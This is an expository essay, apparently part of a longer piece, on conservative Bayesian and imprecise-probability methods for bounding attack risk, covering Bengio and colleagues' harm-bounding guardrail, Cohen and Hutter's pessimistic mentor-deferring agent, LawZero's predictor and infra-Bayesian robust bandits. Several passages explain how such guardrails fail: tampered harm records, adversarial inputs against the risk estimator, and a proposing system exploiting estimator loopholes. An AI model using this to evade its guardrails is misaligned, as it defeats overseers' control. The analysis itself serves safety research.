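This approach is known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor decides which quantity matters, writes down only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and considers every prior consistent with them. The assessor then uses Bayes' rule to update each prior on the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

For example, let an engineer be 90% sure, before any tests, that R is at most 0.0001. After N clean tests drawn from the real mix of attacks, how sure must the engineer be that R is at most 0.001? The worst prior puts the 90% at 0.0001, where clean tests are least likely within the permitted range, and the other 10% just above 0.001, where the claim is false but clean tests are as likely as possible. The confidence is therefore at least

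0.9 × 0.9999ᴺ / (0.9 × 0.9999ᴺ + 0.1 × 0.999ᴺ)

For N = 3,000, this is 99.3%. The upper limit on the chance that the next attack succeeds, which comes from a different worst prior, is about 0.00011. Both figures are better than the uniform prior's 95% and 0.00033. The method is conservative only relative to the engineer's statement, which was strong, since a uniform prior gives a probability of only 0.01% to a risk of 0.0001 or less.

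Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the unstated part of a prior can matter. Their assessor wants to be 99% sure that a system will handle the next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, this requires 4,602 failure-free demands. If the assessor states only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate (below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000), the worst prior consistent with them requires 46,861. If one demand fails, the required totals are 9,229 and 52,320, respectively.

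If the assessor raises the boundary between the upper two ranges from 0.0001 to anything above about 0.00022, no number of successes after a single failure is enough. The worst prior puts all of the middle range's probability at its upper end, where the system is slightly too unreliable for the target, and nothing the assessor said rules this out. Salako and Muhammad defend such results as showing what the evidence can't support. As the assessor divides the prior into more and narrower ranges, the answer approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

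The worst case can also include dependence between test results. Salako and Zhao let an assessor assign, for example, 5% credence to positive correlation, where one success makes another more likely. In the extreme case, the first result determines all the others, so a system with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 passes any number of tests with probability of about 0.9999. The worst prior assigns the 5% to such systems. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's confidence first rises, because independent tests would have exposed most bad systems. It later falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes is more likely under this extreme correlation than under independence with almost any small failure rate.

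Testers of AI systems have reason to take this possibility seriously because many attack prompts are near-duplicates. In Salako and Zhao's preliminary results, giving some prior probability to the system having no faults greatly reduced the problem. The opposite possibility, that the tests are negatively correlated, made no noticeable difference when the tests had found no failures.

### Arbitrary edges and sets that never learn

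Critics of credal sets ask why evidence too weak to justify one number should justify a set with exact boundaries. In the running example, assuming 1% contamination among tested classes gives a limit of 0.0047 and assuming 5% gives 0.020, so the choice of ε matters about as much as the choice of prior did. Using a set of sets instead raises the same question about its boundaries. An analyst could also put probabilities on the members of the set, but averaging over them to make decisions produces a single distribution again.

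The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that sets are models and should be only as complicated as the task requires. This is a fair defence of using sets, but it doesn't help anyone choose ε. A developer can avoid part of the problem by starting from the claim and finding the largest set that supports it. With the original tests, a limit of 1 in 100 holds for contamination of up to 2.3% among tested classes. Readers can then judge whether 2.3% is enough without accepting the developer's opinion about attackers.

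Making the set very large to avoid arbitrary edges causes another problem, called belief inertia. Suppose the credence in some claim can be anything from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the claim by a factor that depends on the evidence. Unless the evidence is conclusive, the set always contains priors so close to 0 or 1 that the updated credences still cover the whole range. A defender who starts from such a set can therefore read years of inconclusive logs without narrowing the range.

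Walley accepted this consequence, calling such sets "rather trivial models", and recommended nearly vacuous ones instead. For the attack classes, one nearly vacuous set contains every Dirichlet prior whose starting counts add up to 1. Before any data, the expected share of class 3 can be almost anything between 0 and 1. After 100 logged attacks with none from class 3, it is at most 1/101. The data can narrow the range this much because the set excludes priors with large starting counts, which the same data would change less. If the counts could add up to 10, the upper limit after the same log would be 10/110, or about 9%.

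The justification for excluding the stubborn priors is less clear. Many supporters of credal sets want beliefs to reflect only the evidence, and before any data arrive, the evidence doesn't rule those priors out. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the dilemma of either keeping all the priors and learning nothing or dropping some for reasons other than evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is widespread, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of credal sets avoids it. For a safety guarantee, a stated limit on stubbornness is acceptable if the attackers' habits are stable, but if attackers can change their methods suddenly, a set that doesn't shrink in response to old logs may be the right one.

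### When evidence widens the range

New evidence can also make a credal set's answer less precise, an effect philosophers call dilation. This is different from the satellites' "probability dilution". The philosopher Roger White illustrated dilation with a painted coin, but the two filters can also illustrate it. Filter A works best against attack a, and filter B against attack b. The developer picks a filter by a fair coin toss for each attack, and has no idea how often attackers use attack a. After an attack, a monitor reports only whether the filter matched the attack.

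Before the report, the probability that filter A was running is exactly one half. If attackers use *a* with probability *p*, a report of "match" changes the probability of filter A to *p*, and a report of "no match" changes it to 1 − *p*. Since *p* can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the new probability. The developer therefore knows in advance that either report will turn a precise credence into a vacuous one. White considered this a sign that something is wrong with credal sets.

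Defenders answer that every distribution in the set was updated correctly on the report. A developer who was sure that attackers use a would learn from a match that filter A was running, and one who was sure of b would learn the opposite. The report is relevant to which filter was running, but its meaning depends on the unknown p. The two reports also leave the developer in different states, even though the range for filter A is the same after each. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so abandoning credal sets wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

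The statistician I. J. Good proved, roughly, that free information never makes decisions worse on average for someone with a single credence. This result can fail for credal sets because of dilation, and a developer who quotes only upper probabilities may have an incentive not to look at a report. A regulator could reduce that incentive by requiring developers to decide in advance which data they will use.

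### Elga's two bets

Someone who accepts credal sets as a description of belief still needs a rule for acting on them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no acceptable rule exists. His argument uses two bets, restated here as a developer's options to buy two filters. Filter 1 costs £10,000 and saves £25,000 if attackers use technique a. Filter 2 costs the same and saves £25,000 if they use technique b. Attackers will use exactly one of the two techniques, and the developer's probability for b ranges from 10% to 80%.

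| | Attackers use a | Attackers use b | Expected gain over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | £15,000 | −£10,000 | −£5,000 to £12,500 |
| Filter 2 | −£10,000 | £15,000 | −£7,500 to £10,000 |
| Both | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |

A seller offers filter 1 and then filter 2, and the developer knows both offers in advance. A developer who judges each offer by its lowest expected gain rejects both and gives up a guaranteed £5,000. Levi's and Walley's rules allow the developer to reject both offers but don't require it. Elga considers rejecting both irrational, whatever the developer believes about the attackers.

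Elga also rejects the obvious repairs. Acting on the midpoint of the range, 45%, would prevent the mistake, but a developer willing to do that could have adopted 45% as a credence from the start. Another repair is to narrow the range after each choice, which Elga compares to becoming confident that it will rain because one has put on a raincoat. Under a third, the developer must buy filter 2 because it earlier refused filter 1. Elga sees no reason why the refusal should affect the decision, since it doesn't change what filter 2 costs or saves.

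Levi had already accepted that a rational person may reject both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Other philosophers found a rule that forbids rejecting both bets, which Elga acknowledged in an erratum. Bradley and Steele object that this rule gives strange advice in other cases. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers another rule that handles the two bets, then constructs a more elaborate sequence that is harder for credal sets to handle.

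An organisation that can plan its purchases together has a simpler remedy, which is to apply the worst-case rule to whole plans. Under that rule, it would buy both filters, because buying both has a lowest expected gain of £5,000 and buying neither has a gain of zero. The danger is greater when separate teams each assess one safeguard against the attacker who makes it look worst, because each team may then reject a safeguard that would be worth buying together with the others.

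### The price of the worst case

A worst-case rule bases the choice of defence on the least favourable distribution in the set, even if nobody thinks that distribution is likely. Suppose the developer with defences A and B believes that the share of attack a is between 60% and 90%, and that shares near 90% are the most plausible. The lowest limit available over this set is 0.073, from the random mix of the two filters. A developer who knows nothing about attackers would get the same limit, because the set includes the least favourable prior, in which the share of attack a is two thirds.

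Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so it allows the developer to run A all the time. The limit over the set is then 0.086, slightly higher than with the mix, but the risk is much lower in the case the developer considers most likely. If attackers can respond to the choice of A, however, the share of attack a may fall below 60%, and then the limit of 0.086 no longer holds.

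## Taking the worst prediction among plausible theories

To apply a worst-case rule over a credal set, someone must decide which distributions belong in the set. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) leave much of that decision to Bayes' rule. They want to build a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. (Michael Cohen is not the Cohen who worked on the randomized smoothing paper.) In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio prefers checking case by case because tests are only spot checks.

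Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee of experts, each of whom has a theory. All the theories fit the data equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten experts give a proposed action a 1% chance of causing harm, and the tenth gives it 60%. The average is 6.9%, which is far too low if the tenth expert is right. The highest prediction, 60%, is not too low, whichever expert is right. In practice, some theories are more credible than others, so Bengio and colleagues weight each theory by its posterior probability and ignore those that the data have made implausible.

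The guarantee combines the Bayesian, imprecise and frequentist forms. A Bayesian posterior determines which theories are plausible, the bound comes from the worst prediction among them, and it holds with a stated frequency if one of the theories considered is true.

### Independent data

The simplest version assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same source, as with a fixed attacker. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts. The guardrail then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. In the committee example, the tenth expert's theory determines the bound until one of the other theories is more than 60 times as plausible.

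The proof relies on the true theory's posterior tending to 1, which happens if the theory has a positive prior and no two theories are identical. From some point on, the true theory is then the most plausible, and another theory can have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only by predicting more harm. The bound is therefore at least as high as the true probability of harm.

A developer can't tell from the theorem when that point has come. Suppose one theory predicts that attacks succeed 1 time in 100, another predicts 2 times in 100, and both start out equally likely. If the second is true, it typically takes about 770 attacks for the odds in its favour to reach 20 to 1.

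### Data that change over time

When attackers drift or adapt, the observations are no longer independent. A theory must then be a probability distribution over whole sequences, which gives the probability of each observation given the earlier ones. The true theory's posterior may never approach 1 in this setting, but it rarely falls very far.

To see why, suppose two theories each start with a probability of 1/2. The true theory gives a probability of 0.2 that the next attack uses a new technique, and the other gives 0.6. If the attack uses the technique, the true theory's posterior falls to 1/4, and if not, it rises to 2/3. The reciprocals of these posteriors are 4 and 1.5. Their average, weighted by the true theory's probabilities, is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, which is also the reciprocal of the starting probability.

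In general, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never increases on average, which makes it a "supermartingale". Ville's theorem, which gave the bettor's £1 at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, applies here too. For any δ between 0 and 1,

Pr(the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ × its prior) ≤ δ

Bengio and colleagues use this to decide which theories to keep. They rank the theories by plausibility and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Since the combined posterior can't exceed 1, a theory with a posterior of α or more always stays in. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory therefore stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it does,

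P(harm under the true theory) ≤ max P(harm under theory i), over all theories i in the set

The 1 − δ probability covers every action at every time together, so the developer does not need to fix the number of decisions in advance.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely theories and δ is 0.05. Then α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A theory leaves the set only if the data reduce its probability to less than a twentieth of its starting value, so the excluded theories together never hold more than 5% of the posterior. A theory with a posterior of 0.0001 stays in the set, and if it predicts certain harm, the bound is 1, even though the theory adds only 0.0001 to the average prediction.

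With unequal priors, the developer can't calculate the right α, because it depends on the prior of the true theory and nobody knows which theory is true. The developer has to assume a lower bound for that prior.

Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that does not require selecting a set of theories. It takes the largest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted probability of harm, as in the independent case, and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. With 1,024 theories, this means multiplying by 20,480. If a theory with a posterior of 99% puts the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 20, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

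### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulation small enough for them to calculate the posterior exactly. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, called arms. Each arm has ten features that are randomly present or absent, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. The reward is the number of those features the arm has, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts with equal credence in all of them.

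If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average payoff of the best arm, the machine explodes and the agent dies. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so it is drawn towards danger, much as a company might be when profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a limit C, and the episode ends early if it blocks all ten. The results come from 10,000 episodes:

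| Guardrail | Source of the harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true probability | Almost no deaths when C is low, many when C is 0.1 |
| Posterior average | The average over all theories | No deaths when C is low; frequent deaths and usually less reward than with cheating when C is higher |
| Independent-data bound | The theory with the largest product | Few deaths and little reward |
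| Set bound, α near 0 | The worst theory in a large set | Blocks almost everything, so few deaths and little reward |
| Set bound, α near 1 | The worst theory in a very small set | Rarely blocks anything, so frequent deaths |

Even the cheating guardrail fails at C = 0.1, because it limits the risk of each action separately. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, an agent that takes 25 actions has a 93% chance of dying.

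Raising α increases the agent's reward up to a point. When C is 0.1, early deaths eventually become so common that the reward falls again. At intermediate values of α, the set bound does about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The theorem's guarantee requires a very small α, at which the guardrail lets the agent do little.

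Bengio and colleagues ran another 10,000 episodes, with the agent choosing arms at random and no guardrail intervening, to compare the set bound with the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds 1/1,024, but the bound was still often high enough at larger values, mostly for the safer actions. When α was large, the bound was usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 50%. The average therefore doesn't show how the bound performs in the cases an attacker would look for, and the filter's 95% coverage has the same limitation.

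The simulation also drew each hidden list from the agent's prior, so the true theory was always among the 1,024. The experiment therefore shows how cautious the guardrails are when their main assumption holds, but it doesn't test that assumption.

### Attackers who are missing from the list

Because a theory covers whole sequences, it can describe an attacker who waits, changes gradually or studies the defence. But the guarantee holds only if the true process, including how the attacker chooses, is among the theories with a positive prior.

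Take the developer who runs defence A, against which attack a succeeds 1% of the time and attack b 20%. Suppose every theory on the developer's list gives attack b a fixed share of between 10% and 20% of attacks, so the bound never exceeds 0.048. The real attackers use b for a tenth of their first 1,000 attacks, then for every attack after that. On attack 1,001, the risk jumps to 0.20, which no theory on the list predicted.

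If the list had included a theory with this switch, the guardrail could have accounted for the change. The switching theory makes the same predictions for the first 1,000 attacks as the theory with a constant 10% share, so the data can't make it less plausible relative to the constant-share theory. If its prior was not too small, it would still be in the set, and the bound for attack 1,001 would be 0.20. A guardrail that used the posterior average would give a much lower figure if the switching theory had a low posterior.

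But the developer doesn't know when the attackers will switch. If there is a theory for every possible date, one of them always predicts a switch on the next attack. As long as those theories stay above the cutoff, the bound is 0.20 for every attack, the same bound the developer could have found by assuming the worst attack from the start.

More data does not necessarily help if the true theory is not among those considered. Bengio and colleagues show this with a coin-toss example that also works for attacks. Suppose each attack is independently a or b with equal probability, but the developer considers only two theories, in which b has a share of 40% or 60%. Each theory has a prior of one half, so with δ = 0.05 the cutoff is just under 0.025. Each a attack multiplies the odds in favour of the 40% theory by 1.5, and each b attack divides them by 1.5. When there have been ten more a attacks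 than b attacks, the odds are 58 to 1 in favour of the 40% theory, and the 60% theory drops out of the plausible set. The bound for defence A is then 0.086, although the true risk is 0.105. A lead of ten is certain to occur eventually and to keep recurring, so the developer will repeatedly be confident of a bound that is too low.

Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth when the true theory is not among the candidates. The harm bound can still fail, because a theory can be close to the truth in its predictions about the data and still underestimate harm. The two theories in the example are equally close to the truth.

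Attackers can also corrupt the data. While the judge makes no mistakes, a guardrail that learns from records of harm can't distinguish between "harm occurred" and "the judge recorded harm". Two theories that differ only in this way keep the same relative plausibility, so a small enough α keeps both in the set. Once someone deceives the judge, the records count against the correct theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if the correct theory treats tampering with the records as harm, the AI system could avoid even a first act of tampering. This would restrain the system's own actions, but outsiders could still tamper with the records without the guardrail's approval.

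### Can anyone check the assumption?

Realizability is the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned 2026 draft, argues that checking this assumption is as hard as the original problem. Knowing that the list contains a correct theory would require verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm could arise, and a developer who could do that would hardly need the bound. The draft has little authority, since the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written by language models. But Bengio and colleagues state the condition themselves, and their coin-toss example shows how the posterior behaves when it does not hold.

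The objection is strongest for a short list of attackers. A developer could instead include every process that a computer program can simulate, which makes it much easier to believe that the list contains the true one. But each theory then gets a tiny prior. A common choice halves the prior for every extra bit in the program, so an attacker whose behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. With α that small, the set also contains programs that fit all the data so far but predict disaster from the next action, like the slightly longer programs that troubled Steinhardt. The bound would then be close to 1 for almost every action, which makes it less useful than the bound from a short list.

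### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already used the same supermartingale argument in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, where they also used theories that predict disaster as a safeguard. Their idealized agent collects the most plausible theories until they cover a fraction β of its posterior. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those theories. It can also hand control to a mentor, either a person or a program that people already trust.

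Consider an event E that has never happened, such as the agent sending a customer's file to a stranger. For the true theory there is a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. No data can separate the two before E happens, so the twin's plausibility remains a constant fraction c of the true theory's. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is in the agent's set, and any plan that causes E immediately looks worthless. The agent either does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

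1 − (1 − β)/(c × prior of the true theory)

Nobody has to define E in advance, but the agent's theories must be complex enough to detect it. With a prior of 1/1,024 and c = 1/100, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone at first, which would in practice raise the agent's starting credence in the true theory.

They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. An extremely cautious agent can therefore still be useful in the long run, though the proof doesn't establish how long it takes to match the mentor.

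The safety theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's theories, and it protects only against unprecedented events. Once an attacker has tricked the mentor into sending a file to a stranger, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design. Instead of searching for the worst theory, their agent maximizes its expected reward in the ordinary Bayesian way, but its prior allows for a very large negative reward, while real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has come to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose by trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls too low, and also at random times, which become less frequent. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a rate at which the agent catches up with its best mentor, which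 the 2020 paper did not. They also describe the earlier safety bound as looser, because it depends on the complexity of the environment. Their proofs still require the prior to include the true environment.

### Open problems and later work

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including the overcaution in their experiment, for which they suggest a mentor like Cohen and Hutter's. A real guardrail would also have to estimate the posterior over a vast number of theories and then find the most cautious plausible one before each action. They propose training neural networks to do both. A complete theory of the world would be too large to handle, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations. Someone must also translate a definition of harm from ordinary language into an event that can be assigned a probability.

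The remaining problem is error in the estimates, which matters most against attackers. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, so an attacker could target the network that estimates the risk. The AI system that proposes the actions might also learn to exploit loopholes in the estimator. Bengio hopes that more computing power will bring such estimates closer to the true posterior, without requiring ever more data. But the quality of that posterior still depends on the list of theories behind it.

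In July 2026, LawZero, a non-profit organisation co-led by Bengio, released a plan for such an estimator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a neural network to approximate a Bayesian posterior without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too much. The network makes this prediction from its estimate of the posterior, which averages over theories instead of taking the worst prediction among them. The paper assumes that a guardrail with the exact posterior would keep the total risk of a deployment acceptable. It still requires at least one correct model among the hypotheses, which it justifies on the grounds that computer programs can express every known scientific model.

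The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose guarded use adds too much risk. The bound is the product of two numbers, the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors and the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Nobody can compute either number directly. The argument that the share is small assumes that harm requires many coordinated errors. For instance, if a chatbot could harm 100 users only through 100 misjudged replies to each, and each misjudgement had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence. The argument doesn't cover harms that require only one misjudged reply, which may be all an attacker needs.

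The 2026 paper excludes adversarial queries, deliberate misuse and data that an adversary has selected. It also excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system reads, though the paper says the system should have some protection because it would store such text only as a record that somebody wrote it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and adds one-off honest mistakes to these exclusions.

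## Learning when hypotheses leave the attacker's choice open

Each theory behind Bengio's guardrail has to give a probability for everything that might happen, including the attacker's next move. Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, introduced a framework without this requirement in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe a few regularities and leave everything else open, so it is a credal set rather than a single distribution. The learner plans as if an adversary, nicknamed "Murphy", chose the worst behaviour that fits the hypothesis.

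Suppose a learner watches a sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits are fair coin flips, and another agent picks the odd-numbered ones. Before each bit, the learner may bet that it will be a 1, winning £1.20 if it is and losing £1 if it isn't. A bet on an even bit gains 10p on average, but the other agent can make every bet on an odd bit lose by always picking 0. A learner whose hypothesis is only that the even bits are fair flips will therefore bet on those and pass on the rest. It gains an average of 10p per pair of bits, whatever the other agent does.

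A Bayesian needs a probability for the odd bits too. Suppose the Bayesian treats them as independent draws with a fixed, unknown share of 1s, starts from a uniform prior on that share, and bets whenever the probability of a 1 is above 5/11, the break-even point. An agent who knows this can pick 0 when the Bayesian is about to bet and 1 when the Bayesian is about to pass. The share of 1s settles near 5/11, so the Bayesian loses £1 on about six of every eleven odd bits and never wins on one. Including the gains on even bits, the average loss is about 45p per pair.

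A Bayesian with a better theory of the other agent would avoid these losses. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy discussed a similar sequence in which half the bits are always zero and the rest can be anything. The host, Daniel Filan, asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy replied that a Bayesian who did so would make definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was supposed to leave open.

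### Why the opponent is missing from the list

Kosoy's main argument is that a learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the learner itself. But the world contains things more complex than the learner, including other agents. In Kosoy's words, "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." The more powerful of two agents may be able to include an exact model of the other among its hypotheses, but usually they can't both do so.

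A missing hypothesis does more harm in some cases than in others. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) considers a Bayesian who wrongly believes that a sequence comes from a coin with a fixed bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the Bayesian's probability of heads approaches one half, which is a reasonable approximation. But if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, the predictions never settle down, because each run is longer than all the earlier ones together. After 511 flips, 341 of them heads, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of two thirds, and the next 512 flips are all tails.

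Gelb's other example involves two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. An agent called Omega can predict both the answers and how Bob, a Bayesian, will bet. Omega asks Bob one of the questions. Bob wins $1.10 for a correct answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet. Considered alone, a bet on either question has an expected value of 5 cents. But three times in four, Bob would get at least one question wrong, and Omega then asks him that one, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes every way Omega might choose the question in her credal set. Every bet then has a negative expected value in the worst case, so she declines. An attacker who looks for the class of attack that the tests missed acts much like Omega.

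A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that a learner needs to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function gives either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell them apart by asking for the function's value on one fully connected network, where the first is the number of points and the second is 1. A reply conceded this but called such cases contrived. Someone designing a general learner doesn't know in advance what the world is like, so the list of hypotheses has to be very broad. It is implausible that such a list could include an exact description of the universe and still be feasible to learn from.

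A related difficulty arises in a game between two learners, even with unlimited computing power. A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who know the game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a class H, and each wants low regret against every strategy in H.

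Suppose Alice is a developer choosing between filters, Bob is an attacker choosing between techniques, and H contains only strategies that use each option in a fixed proportion. To do well against every strategy in H, Alice has to observe Bob's proportions and adjust. Her own proportions then change, so her strategy is outside H and Bob is wrong to assume that it is in H. Adding her strategy to H may not help, because doing well against the larger class may require a strategy outside that class too.

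The grain of truth problem is to find a natural, general class of hypotheses that contains its own learners. Kosoy and Pathak consider it open, despite some progress with "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that let agents include each other among their hypotheses. Kosoy calls that approach fragile because the agents must agree in advance on the type of oracle and the prior. Attackers and defenders have no reason to agree on either.

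### Learning with incomplete hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian learner can still have a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and each hypothesis is a credal set. To value a plan, the learner takes the worst expected result within each hypothesis and averages these results, weighted by the prior. If the true process lies in one of the sets, the learner can discover the regularity that set describes and use it.

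Updating is harder than in the Bayesian case. In an example of Appel and Kosoy's, the learner sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two payment schemes applies:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme 1 | 1 for "heads", 0 for "tails" | 0 for "heads", 1 for "tails" |
| Scheme 2 | 0 for "heads", 1 for "tails" | 0.5 for either |

Before the flip, the best fixed plan is to say "tails" whatever happens, which pays at least 0.5 on average. If the coin lands heads and the learner then considers only that column, either answer could pay 0, so the learner has no reason to keep to its plan. Appel and Kosoy solve this by carrying forward what each scheme would have paid, on average, if the coin had landed tails: 0.5 under scheme 1 and 0.25 under scheme 2. With these added, "tails" again has the better worst case, 0.5 against 0.25.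 As with Elga's two bets, the worst-case rule works for whole plans but can go wrong if the learner applies it one step at a time.

### The robust bandit game

Kosoy and Pathak study incomplete hypotheses in a repeated game called a robust bandit. For every arm x (an option the learner can choose), a hypothesis h gives a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. The learner knows the list of hypotheses and the reward r(x, y) for each arm and outcome. At the start, the adversary picks the true hypothesis h* from the list and keeps it secret. Each of T rounds then has four steps:

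1. The learner picks an arm xₜ.
2. The adversary picks any distribution Pₜ in h*(xₜ).
3. Chance draws an outcome yₜ from Pₜ, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(xₜ, yₜ).

The value of an arm is its lowest expected reward under the hypothesis, and the value of the hypothesis is that of its best arm:

v(x) = min E[r(x, y)], over all P in h(x)

V = max v(x), over all arms x

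Regret compares the learner's rewards with V*, the value of the true hypothesis:

R(T) = T × V* − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)]

In the example of the developer with filters A and B, the reward is 1 for each attack that fails. One hypothesis is that the original table of success rates holds and attackers are free to choose a or b each time. Filter A then blocks at least 80% of attacks and filter B at least 90%, so V is 0.90. The secret 30–70 mix guaranteed more, but here the attacker sees the developer's choice before attacking. A second hypothesis is that filter A lets through only 5% of b attacks, fewer than the developer thought. Filter A then blocks at least 95% of attacks, so V is 0.95.

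Suppose the first hypothesis is true and attackers start by using only a. A developer who runs A can't tell which hypothesis is true, but this does no harm while attackers keep to a, because A blocks 99% of those attacks. If they switch to b, the developer will soon see from the extra failures that A is weak and can change to B. A regret of at most R after 10,000 attacks means the developer blocked at least 9,000 − R of them on average, whatever the attackers did.

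The Hedge algorithm also needed no attack distribution, but it was given the result that every filter would have had on each prompt. Kosoy and Pathak note that when a learner gets only the result of the option it tried, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies it is compared against. That makes such guarantees useless for very large classes of policies. Hypotheses help because the result of trying one option can also provide information about others.

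### What a computer can learn efficiently

An earlier paper by Kosoy showed that regret need only grow in proportion to √T for a large family of robust bandits, but did not show that a computer could achieve this in a reasonable time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem and the number of rounds.

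In this special case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, in any number of dimensions, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. The adversary may use any distribution whose average satisfies these equations. A technical condition rules out equations whose solutions barely touch the ball.

The algorithm keeps track of a region of arm-and-outcome combinations that it treats as familiar. It scores each arm by

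U(x) = min [r(x, y) + λp(x, y)], over all outcomes y

where p is larger for less familiar combinations and λ is about √T. The learner is thus pessimistic about familiar outcomes, but it discounts bad outcomes that it has no experience of. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome becomes too surprising, then enlarges the region and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the region's size that can't grow beyond a certain limit, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T. Each one costs about √T in regret. An attacker who keeps changing tactics within the true hypothesis can therefore surprise the learner only a limited number of times.

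No algorithm can improve on √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak's first version, which changed arms only after blocks of fixed length, had regret of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the bound to √T. Over a million rounds, this improvement reduces the growth term from 10,000 to 1,000. The full bound also includes a factor that depends on the dimensions and the technical condition.

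Small changes to the special case make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance unless the widely held belief that P ≠ NP is wrong. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms form a shape with flat faces such as a cube, or if the coefficients of the outcome in the equations may depend on the arm. In all three cases, even a learner who knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak prove this by encoding hard problems about networks as robust bandits. In a fourth example, finding the best arm is easy for a learner who knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

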